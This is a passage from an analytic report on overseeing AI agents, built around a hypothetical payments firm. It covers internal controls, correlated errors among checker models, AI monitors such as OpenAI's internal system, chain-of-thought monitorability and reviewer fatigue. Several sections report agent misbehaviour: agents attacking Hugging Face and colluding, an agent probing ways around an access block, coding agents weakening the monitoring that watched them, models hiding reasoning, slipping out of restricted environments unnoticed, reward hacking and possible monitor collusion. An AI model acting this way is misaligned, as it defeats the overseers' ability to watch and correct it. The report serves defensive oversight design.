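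COSO's suggestions for managing these risks follow the five components. The firm appoints a steward for each workflow and decides which changes need approval. It tests unusual cases and looks for conflicts of duty that the agent's decisions might create. Before changing how work is routed, it simulates the change and gets approval from more than one person. Users can see why an item came to them, are told about changes, and know where to take a dispute. Afterwards, the firm checks whether work went where policy required and looks for trends in how often people override the agent.

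In an illustrative case, an agent sends audit papers to a junior employee because the data on staff expertise is wrong. The steward responds by adding a second check for high-risk papers.

The profile offers little for agents with more discretion. It treats an agent mainly as something that sends work to the right place, but a dispute agent also decides how thoroughly to investigate. COSO suggests three measures for workflows: the share of automatic approvals that stay within the rules, the rate of overrides and escalations, and the number of conflicts of duty. All three could have stayed the same when the agents stopped opening merchants' evidence. The profile also has no controls on agents' credentials, total spending or messages to each other.

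Some of these gaps exist because COSO's 2026 guidance limits its scope. It excludes automation that follows fixed rules, and it does not repeat established guidance on network security, changes to non-AI software or segregation of duties in a firm's main business software. COSO says those established controls remain necessary. The $50 limit in the payment software is one of them, so a firm could follow the 2026 guidance closely and still have no spending limit. The guidance also gives illustrative cases but does not measure whether firms that follow it have fewer errors.

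### Reconciliation and control over changes

Reconciliation compares two records of the same activity. If the agents record $400,000 of refunds on Tuesday and the bank shows $412,000, somebody has to explain the difference. The comparison is useful because the agents don't write the bank's record.

Firms already apply checks of this type to AI models. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an invoice workflow built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. After the model reads an invoice, fixed code puts the numbers into a standard format, looks for duplicates and matches the result against a database. Some cases then go to a person.

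In COSO's example of automatic reconciliation, an agent posts a match only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and sample cases are then checked. These safeguards matter because lowering the threshold slightly is an easy way to clear a backlog, and repeated small reductions can remove the control.

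Prompts and models need the same protection. COSO recommends treating prompts as controlled settings, with a version history, approvals and a way to restore the previous version. Suppliers can also change a model without any action by the firm. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes tests of AI models as checkers of agents' actions. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but received Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered. A firm that records only the model it requested would miss such a change.

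### One agent prepares and another checks

The payments company could have one agent prepare each payment and a second check it. The number of wrong payments that get through is

payments × P(preparer errs) × P(checker accepts, given that the preparer erred)

Suppose the preparer makes errors in 1% of 20,000 payments a day, or 200 payments. If the checker misses 10% of these errors, 20 wrong payments go through each day. Now suppose both agents run on the same model and tend to misread the same documents, so the checker misses 60% of the errors. Then 120 wrong payments go through each day.

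The last factor in the formula is conditional, so staff need to test the checker on errors the preparer makes. If they test it on errors they invented, they may find that it misses 10%, but that isn't the rate the formula uses. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) uses a similar formula for AI analysis of medical data, with a fixed check between the two agents. If the fixed check reliably catches a type of error, such as a refund larger than the original charge, that type can't get through, no matter how similar the agents are.

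In this example, reducing the errors that the checker shares with the preparer helps more than improving how well the checker catches the others. A 60% miss rate could arise if the checker always accepted the 56% of errors that it shared with the preparer and missed a tenth of the rest. Halving its miss rate on the rest would reduce the daily total only from 120 to about 116, whereas halving the shared errors would reduce it to 70.

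A checker also rejects some correct payments. If each checker rejects 2% of the 19,800 correct ones, the independent checker sends people 576 cases a day, 180 of them real errors, and the shared-model checker sends 476, 80 of them real errors. A manager could mistake the shared-model checker's shorter queue for an improvement, even though that checker catches 100 fewer errors a day.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

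COSO lists comparing the outputs of independent models as one way to validate AI, but the evidence suggests that different models are only partly independent.

Yang's experiment is the closest to the payments case. Yang had four AI models and a set of 174 fixed rules check 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. They should have blocked 560 of the actions. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their mistakes had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. When one model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

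On their own, the fixed rules were less accurate, missing 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these models. That is close to the rate we would expect if the two checks missed actions independently. A firm choosing a second check should therefore look at what it catches that the first one misses, not just at its accuracy. But the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases from areas they were not designed for, and Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the rules.

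Larger studies find the same pattern in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (The 60% in the payments example is a different measure, because it also depends on how often the checker is wrong at all.) The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

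This weakens voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many of them shared. Adding copies of the same model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents on the same model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

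It is less clear whether changing supplier helps. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made the same errors somewhat more often. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that their general ability predicted how alike they were, but sharing a supplier had no significant effect. With only seven models, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

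Models from different suppliers can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Direct tests of checking give more support for using a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when the answers resembled their own. Checking worked best across model families, and better for mathematics and logic than for factual recall. An agent comparing a refund with the original charge therefore probably has an easier job than one judging whether a customer's story is plausible.

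In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by an AI model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the best of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

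A checker that runs on the preparer's model should at least start in a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged their own actions more leniently in the conversation where they had produced them. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

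Different models can still fail together if they receive the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers deciding by majority vote on cases they should have rejected. The majority normally let through about 1% of these cases or fewer, but it let through 82% to 99.6% when the reviewers shared a fault, such as a bad document search or a broken tool. The payments company's checker should therefore fetch the merchant's evidence itself instead of accepting the preparer's copy.

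*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends listing which agents share a base model, training data or prompting strategy, and considering more variety in these, especially where one AI checks another. A firm can use the list to decide which pairs of agents to test first.

### Whether separate agents can have separate duties

In a human accounts department, segregation of duties means the clerk who adds a supplier can't also approve payments to it. Stealing then takes two people, and either could refuse or report the other.

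Some designers apply this separation directly to agents. Microsoft's guidance, as Jing describes it, recommends using several agents where work crosses a compliance boundary, for example with one agent preparing financial transactions and another validating them. *L3M* enforces a similar split in software, so an agent that prepares a letter can't send it. On this view, the separation is real because neither agent has the access to finish the job alone.

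The opposing view is that agents lack the independence that makes segregation of duties work. Kovrr, in an industry analysis that Jing quotes, argues that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". Two agents may be copies of one model, and neither has a job to lose. Agents can also cooperate on forbidden work without anyone telling them to, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

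The two sides are talking about different benefits of segregating duties. Splitting access limits what one faulty or hijacked agent can do, even if both agents run on the same model, provided that software outside them enforces the split. It does not give the firm a second independent judgement, and the shared-error figures suggest that a second agent's judgement is often worth much less than it appears. For large payments, a fixed rule or a person should provide the second check.

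Segregating duties between people also matters more than before. COSO advises separating the ability to configure an AI from the authority to approve its outputs. If one engineer can edit the instructions of both the agent that prepares a payment and the agent that checks it, that engineer controls the whole payment, however many agents handle it.

### What internal control leaves to other parts of the firm

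Of Beer's functions, internal control supports System 3 most, because managers use permissions, budgets and reconciliations to restrain the teams day to day. COSO's advice to tell other teams before data rules change covers part of System 2. Its suggestion that people periodically repeat automated reconciliations by hand is a small System 3* check. COSO also wants firms to reassess risks when suppliers, models or laws change, which covers part of System 4.

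Internal control largely lacks Beer's algedonic alarm. COSO asks firms to tell governance bodies about material deficiencies, but somebody first has to judge how serious each one is, and Beer meant the alarm to avoid that delay. Internal control also depends on System 5 for its objectives. If the company has never decided what share of doubtful claims to refund, there is no target for permissions and limits to enforce.

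The doubtful $50 refunds would pass every control described here. The money goes to the right card, the company's records match the bank's, and the checker approves if its instructions define a valid refund as one of $50 or less. To find the problem, a person or an automated system has to review how the agents reached their decisions.

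## AI models that monitor other agents

An AI monitor can examine how an agent reached a decision, because it reads the record of the agent's work as well as the final payment. At the payments company, a monitor could notice that a dispute agent approved a $40 refund without opening the merchant's evidence. A spending limit or a bank reconciliation would not reveal this. The monitor can also read all 20,000 actions a day, while the ten reviewers can examine 600. But it makes mistakes, and people have to separate its false alarms from real problems.

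### Proposals for making agents visible

AI safety researchers proposed this kind of monitoring when few firms had agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) argues that governing agents requires knowing where they operate, who uses them and for what. It examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier tells anyone dealing with an agent that it is an AI, and can include details about the system and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens so that somebody can intervene. Logs record what the agent received and did so that people can investigate problems later. All three measures expose information about users to whoever holds the data, so the paper weighs how much each one reveals against how much it intrudes on privacy.

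*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, examined the shared systems around agents. It compared them with HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser confirm which website it has reached. With something similar for agents, a merchant's software could confirm that a refund notice came from the payments company's agent and that the company is responsible for that agent. The paper also proposed ways for people to intervene in agents' work, report incidents and reverse what agents have done.

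Adoption has been uneven. Identifiers are the least advanced, and NIST was still working towards standards for them in November 2026. Monitoring has spread mainly among organizations that build or test the most capable models. Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they take effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced real-time monitoring of its own tests after agents on a hacking test acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Organizations that monitor agents also keep logs, because a monitor needs a record to read, but it can still be unclear what those logs prove.

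### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), these agents could access some internal systems, read the code and documentation behind the company's safeguards, and in some cases try to change them.

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. After an employee finished a conversation with an agent, the monitor received the full record, including the instructions, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and its written reasoning. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the employee wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and gave any suspicious case a category and a severity level. People saw only the cases that looked problematic, which kept most conversations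 private.

The monitor reviewed each conversation within 30 minutes of its end and sent the more serious cases to people for review. The 30 minutes don't include the length of the conversation or the time people took to respond. A payments agent that worked in one conversation all day could take 100 actions before such a monitor reviewed any of them. Tarre reports that OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and perhaps eventually check actions before agents carry them out.

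In five months, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of conversations. About 1,000, or roughly seven a day, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, reserved for cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent follows a hidden plan against the people it works for.

The alerts led to changes. In one case, software denied an agent access, and the agent tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own standing instructions had encouraged these attempts, so it rewrote them. It then checked whether the change had worked and found that similar incidents had become less frequent but had not stopped.

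The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret, because OpenAI could not confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. If the monitor had a 90% chance of recognising each case of scheming, independently of the others, it would have only a 1% chance of missing both of two cases. If it had a 10% chance of recognising each one, it would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 28 cases. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every conversation that employees had separately reported, but employees report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how well the monitor catches the hard cases that nobody notices. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real monitoring in several respects.

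Monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom setups and from agents running on employees' own machines. If that share applies to conversations, 10,000 in every 10 million could go unmonitored. Those conversations are the unusual ones, so finding no problems in the other 99.9% is weak evidence about them.

### After the July incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test, so the coverage figure for coding traffic did not apply to them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitoring it later deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but the gap OpenAI acknowledged is common. A firm can report very high coverage of its dispute agents while leaving out test runs, pilot projects and agents that a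 supplier operates.

OpenAI has since widened its coverage. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 29, 2026) states that the company monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The system now has four automated layers, from lowest to highest: activation probes (small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal signals), a model that reviews records, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings.

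Layered monitoring saves money because cheap monitors read everything and expensive ones read only what looks suspicious. A detailed investigation by AI can be very expensive. METR's inquiry into the July attack used roughly $400,000 of computing credits (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, so the inquiry cost around $300 per transcript, though that also covered the files from their message board. A payments company would not spend that much to check a $40 refund.

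OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test, with deep access to the company's systems, that found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring as it stood on July 21. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*). These cases support an old lesson from internal control, that agents should have no permission to change the settings of whatever monitors them.

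### How many alerts reviewers can handle

Wrong actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the payments company's monitor catches 90% of wrong actions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Of the 20 errors a day it catches 18. It also flags about 400 of the 19,980 sound actions, so the reviewers receive about 418 alerts, of which 18 are real. In general,

alerts = errors × catch rate + sound actions × false alarm rate

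The false alarm rate matters so much because it applies to the cases without errors, which outnumber the errors by a thousand to one. The table assumes that the catch rate stays at 90%, that reviewers recognise every real error they see, and that they pick alerts at random when there are too many to review.

| Sound actions wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Errors reviewers find |
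|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 | 47% | 18 |
| 1% | 218 | 8% | 18 |
| 2% | 418 | 4% | 18 |
| 5% | 1,017 | 2% | 11 |
| 10% | 2,016 | 1% | 5 |

The ten reviewers can examine 600 cases a day, so they can't keep up with the alerts once the false alarm rate exceeds about 2.9%. Above that rate, additional false alarms reduce the number of errors they find. Even with a 10% false alarm rate, though, the monitor helps them find far more than the 0.6 errors a day they would find by sampling at random. Reviewers may not stay attentive, however, when 96% of alerts are false.

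A false alarm rate near 2% is plausible for a cheap monitor. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a fast classifier over about 220,000 real tool calls by agents, and it flagged 1.73% as dangerous. Olickel found the classifier useful for sorting tool calls but would not trust it to keep agents secure.

OpenAI's moderate alerts were much rarer, at no more than one in 10,000 conversations. The payments company shouldn't copy that rate, because OpenAI's monitor was meant to detect something much less common than an ordinary wrong payment. If one action in 10,000 raised an alert, the reviewers would get two alerts a day, and at least 18 of the 20 errors would go unflagged. A firm has to set its threshold for the fault it wants to find, and a monitor that rarely raises alerts will miss most cases of a common fault.

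The company could instead have a second, more careful monitor read the 418 alerts. If this monitor keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the reviewers receive 56 alerts, 16 of them real. One reviewer could handle these in a day, while the original queue would need seven reviewers. However, the company would miss about two more errors a day, because no later step can recover an error that a monitor has dismissed.

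A monitor also reveals a general rise in errors much sooner. If the agents' error rate doubles, confirmed errors rise from 18 a day to 36, a figure that chance alone would produce on about one day in 8,000. The reviewers' random sample needed about four weeks to show the same change. Managers should track confirmed errors rather than alerts, because alerts rise only from 418 to 435.

Reviewing all 418 alerts also gives the company about 199 bits of information a day on which actions are wrong, well above the 104 it needed to halve the errors that get through.

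The monitor would do better to count the doubtful refunds and report their share each week than to raise an alert for each one. If the agents approve hundreds of claims a day without opening the evidence, that many alerts will make it hard for reviewers to find the payments to wrong accounts. A weekly figure would make a rise from 10% to 60% over three months obvious, even though no single refund is worth eight minutes of a reviewer's time.

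All these figures depend on the catch rate, which firms usually estimate by planting errors. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on constructed records that contain harmful actions. A monitor that catches 90% of planted errors may catch fewer of the errors its agents really make, which is why staff also need to test a checking agent on the preparer's own mistakes.

### Reading an agent's written reasoning

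Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can explain an otherwise puzzling action. For example, the access log might show that a dispute agent didn't open the merchant's file, and its reasoning might show that it skipped the file because its instructions stressed speed. The log is enough to find the fault, but the reasoning shows the company which instruction to change.

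Researchers from many organizations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this opportunity was fragile. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading written reasoning in training. It later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it was using as its monitor in March. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

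Commercial pressure may also reduce how much of their reasoning models write down. OpenAI was reportedly exploring a technique that would have models reveal less of their thinking. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) criticised the technique, arguing that it could make this kind of monitoring difficult or impossible.

A firm that only rents its models can also lead them to write reasoning that avoids alerts. Suppose staff respond to alerts by rewriting the dispute agents' prompt until the alerts stop. The agents may now be opening the evidence, or they may only be describing their work differently. To tell which, staff need a record that doesn't depend on the agents' descriptions, such as the access log.

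### AISI's findings on monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI was likely to become harder to oversee. AISI then tracked this in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

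One of these properties is a model's need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, which gives a monitor something to read. AISI gave models mathematics problems and prevented them from showing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

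These times measure the difficulty of mathematics problems, so they don't apply directly to office work. But most card disputes need much less than 40 minutes of thought. An agent could probably decide many of them with little or no written reasoning, which would leave a monitor that depended on that reasoning with almost nothing to evaluate.

AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at following an instruction to leave particular content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured what models can do when explicitly instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use. In simulations where a monitor read only the models' actions, recent models also left a restricted environment unnoticed more often than earlier ones.

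Models may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be taking an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes good results in such a test less informative about ordinary work, although it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. For the same reason, a firm that plants faults to test its monitor should make them hard to tell from real cases.

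AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The findings give the payments company a reason to build its monitor around actions and treat written reasoning as extra evidence. An agent can think about a refund without writing anything down, but it can't open a file or move money without a tool, and the company can record every tool call.

Activation probes offer another source of evidence. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the job as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as the model works. Closing disputes quickly without investigating them is a similar fault, so such probes could suit the payments company. The technique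 is young, though, and Henry cites a December 2025 assessment by Google DeepMind researchers that most methods for interpreting models struggle with large models doing long tasks. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internal signals, which a firm has with a model it downloads but generally not with one it rents.

### Whether a model can watch its own kind

OpenAI's use of its latest model to monitor agents drew the objection that the monitor may share any faults of the model it monitors. The model is monitored because nobody fully trusts it, and a model that schemed might also decide not to report another copy of itself.

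OpenAI's researchers accepted that collusion between models was a real concern and said the company needed to measure it, but they thought it best for now to rely mainly on the most powerful models as monitors. The misbehaviour they saw most often was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. That would be a strange reason for a monitor to protect another agent, since the monitor's own task is to find misbehaviour. They also said that OpenAI ran several monitors, including older models, over every conversation.

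Evidence from OpenAI supports the claim that stronger models make better judges. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) asked three models to find misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations and rate its severity. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, both in finding real problems without false alarms and in matching human experts' severity ratings. But the published scores combine conversations from GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they can't show whether GPT-5 was more lenient towards its own answers, which is what the objection is about. Work by Lu and colleagues and by Khullar and colleagues suggests that models do favour answers like their own, especially in the conversation where they produced them.

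OpenAI's reply therefore addresses deliberate collusion better than shared mistakes, since a monitor that would report a forged receipt may still fail to recognise that it is forged.

Adding an older model as a second monitor helps only if it catches enough errors the main monitor misses to justify the extra false alarms. Suppose the payments company adds one that catches 70% of errors, wrongly flags 2% of sound actions, and makes mistakes independently of the main monitor. If either monitor can raise an alert, the reviewers receive about 810 alerts a day but can examine only 600. Now suppose half of the 20 daily errors come from misreading a new type of receipt, and the main monitor misreads it too because it runs on the same model as the agents. The main monitor then misses all ten of these errors, while the older model catches seven. The table shows how many errors the reviewers would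 find each day.

| Errors the main monitor shares with the agents | Main monitor alone | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 |
| Half | 9 | 12 |

If there are no shared errors, the second monitor makes the company worse off because its false alarms use up the reviewers' time. If there are many, the second monitor is worth having even though the queue is too long. The company can find out which case applies by checking how many of the errors that customers or the bank discovered were flagged by each monitor. It can also give the older model a narrower job, such as rereading a small sample of the actions that the main monitor passed.

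### The functions that monitors fill

In cybernetic terms, a monitor mainly attenuates variety by reducing 20,000 actions to a few hundred alerts. What reviewers know about the agents therefore depends on which actions it flags. A monitor amplifies the overseers' responses only if it can also act, for instance by holding a payment until someone has looked at it. At a false alarm rate of 2%, holding every flagged action would delay about 400 sound ones a day, so the company might let the monitor hold only large payments.

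A monitor also does part of the work of System 3*, because it reads original records instead of the agents' reports. But it runs the same checks every day, whereas Beer wanted spot checks to find problems nobody had anticipated. Managers can bring it closer to Beer's channel by changing the checks from time to time. One week it might compare letters to customers with the decisions behind them, and the next it might look for merchants who lose unusually many disputes.

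The severity levels can serve as Beer's algedonic alarm, with top-level alerts going straight to a director or the security team. The monitor can raise an alert within seconds, but the agents keep working after the reviewers go home, so the company also has to make sure that someone with the authority to stop payments will answer at night.

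## Human review and approval

A reviewer at the payments company who receives an alert usually has only minutes to decide whether an agent has made a mistake. The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every error they examine. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives good reason to doubt this, particularly when people judge a long series of similar requests.

### Before, during and after an action

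A person can approve an action before an agent takes it, watch the agent at work, or review the work afterwards. Only approval beforehand can reliably stop a wrong payment from leaving the company. The reviewer sees the proposed payment and the agent's reasons for it, but not the consequences. The agent also has to wait for an answer.

Someone watching a dispute agent live might notice that it is about to decide without opening the merchant's evidence, and stop it. But they have to be watching that agent at that moment, and the company has 200 agents. Someone who reviews the case later sees the full record and the result, including any complaint from the merchant, and can compare cases across agents. By then the money may be gone, so later review mainly helps prevent the same mistake from happening again.

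*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that people should review consequential, hard-to-reverse actions before agents take them, because a checkpoint after a payment comes too late. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of agents' actions were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 made clear where in the process a person or a rule could step in. Some developers may have checkpoints they don't describe in public, so a firm choosing an agent should ask where they are.

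Oversight can also begin before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance and worked out a plan with the agent. They also watched it work and reviewed its code.

When people do watch, they mostly correct the agent's direction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reason for stepping in, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

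### How many minutes each case gets

At eight minutes a case, a reviewer can handle 60 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the monitor raises 418 alerts, each of the ten reviewers receives about 42 and can spend more than 11 minutes on each. At 1,017 alerts, each reviewer receives about 102 and has 4.7 minutes per alert. If the company required human approval for all 20,000 daily actions, each reviewer would have 14 seconds for each of 2,000 decisions.

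The reviewers can spend eight minutes on each alert and leave 417 of the 1,017 unread, or read them all in under five minutes each. If they recognise every error they examine at the slower pace, they find about 11 of the 18 errors the monitor flagged. They find more at the faster pace only if they still recognise at least 59% of the errors. A manager who hasn't measured that rate will probably prefer the faster pace, because an empty queue looks better than 417 unread alerts.

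*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce work faster than people can review it. It warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests.

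That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

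The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click through quickly may also reach more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and their main task was coding. A payments reviewer whose whole job is checking cases should do better than 13.6%. But at 13.6%, the company's reviewers would recognise only two or three of the 18 errors flagged each day. The company needs to measure its own reviewers' rate, because all the benefits calculated for its monitor depend on it.

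The same pattern appears in ordinary work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said this. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These figures are self-reported, so they may be too low if developers were reluctant to admit the habit.

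Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on the code fell by 22%.

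Approval rates may instead have risen because the agents got better, which would make approving more of their work sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The reviewers were probably both trusting the agents more and looking less closely, but the data can't separate the two.

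This kind of fatigue predates AI agents. In a 2026 paper that brings together research on oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of alerts in medical software. Among 112 primary care clinicians in New York between 2010 and 2013, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a patient visit. The clinicians ignored alerts and users of agents approve requests, but both groups fall back on the response that lets them continue.

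Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If the payments company trained its agents on its reviewers' approvals, the agents could learn to write requests that tired people accept.

### Automation bias and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing automated systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer who first reads an agent's confident explanation of a refund may look for reasons to agree with it.

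*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were shown the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's suggestions were correct. People did not improve significantly on the questions where the model was wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

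The loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

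This study was observational, so the drop may have had another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload. The AI was also an older image-recognition system that assisted doctors during the procedure, not an agent they supervised. Still, the drop appeared within months among doctors with long experience. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is much weaker evidence about whether someone can catch a forged receipt.

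The payments company has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. Its current reviewers may once have settled disputes themselves, but their replacements will have seen only cases that agents have already decided, and may never learn what a thorough investigation involves.

### Sending fewer and better cases to people

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to ask people less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Software scored 125 difficult agent actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer.

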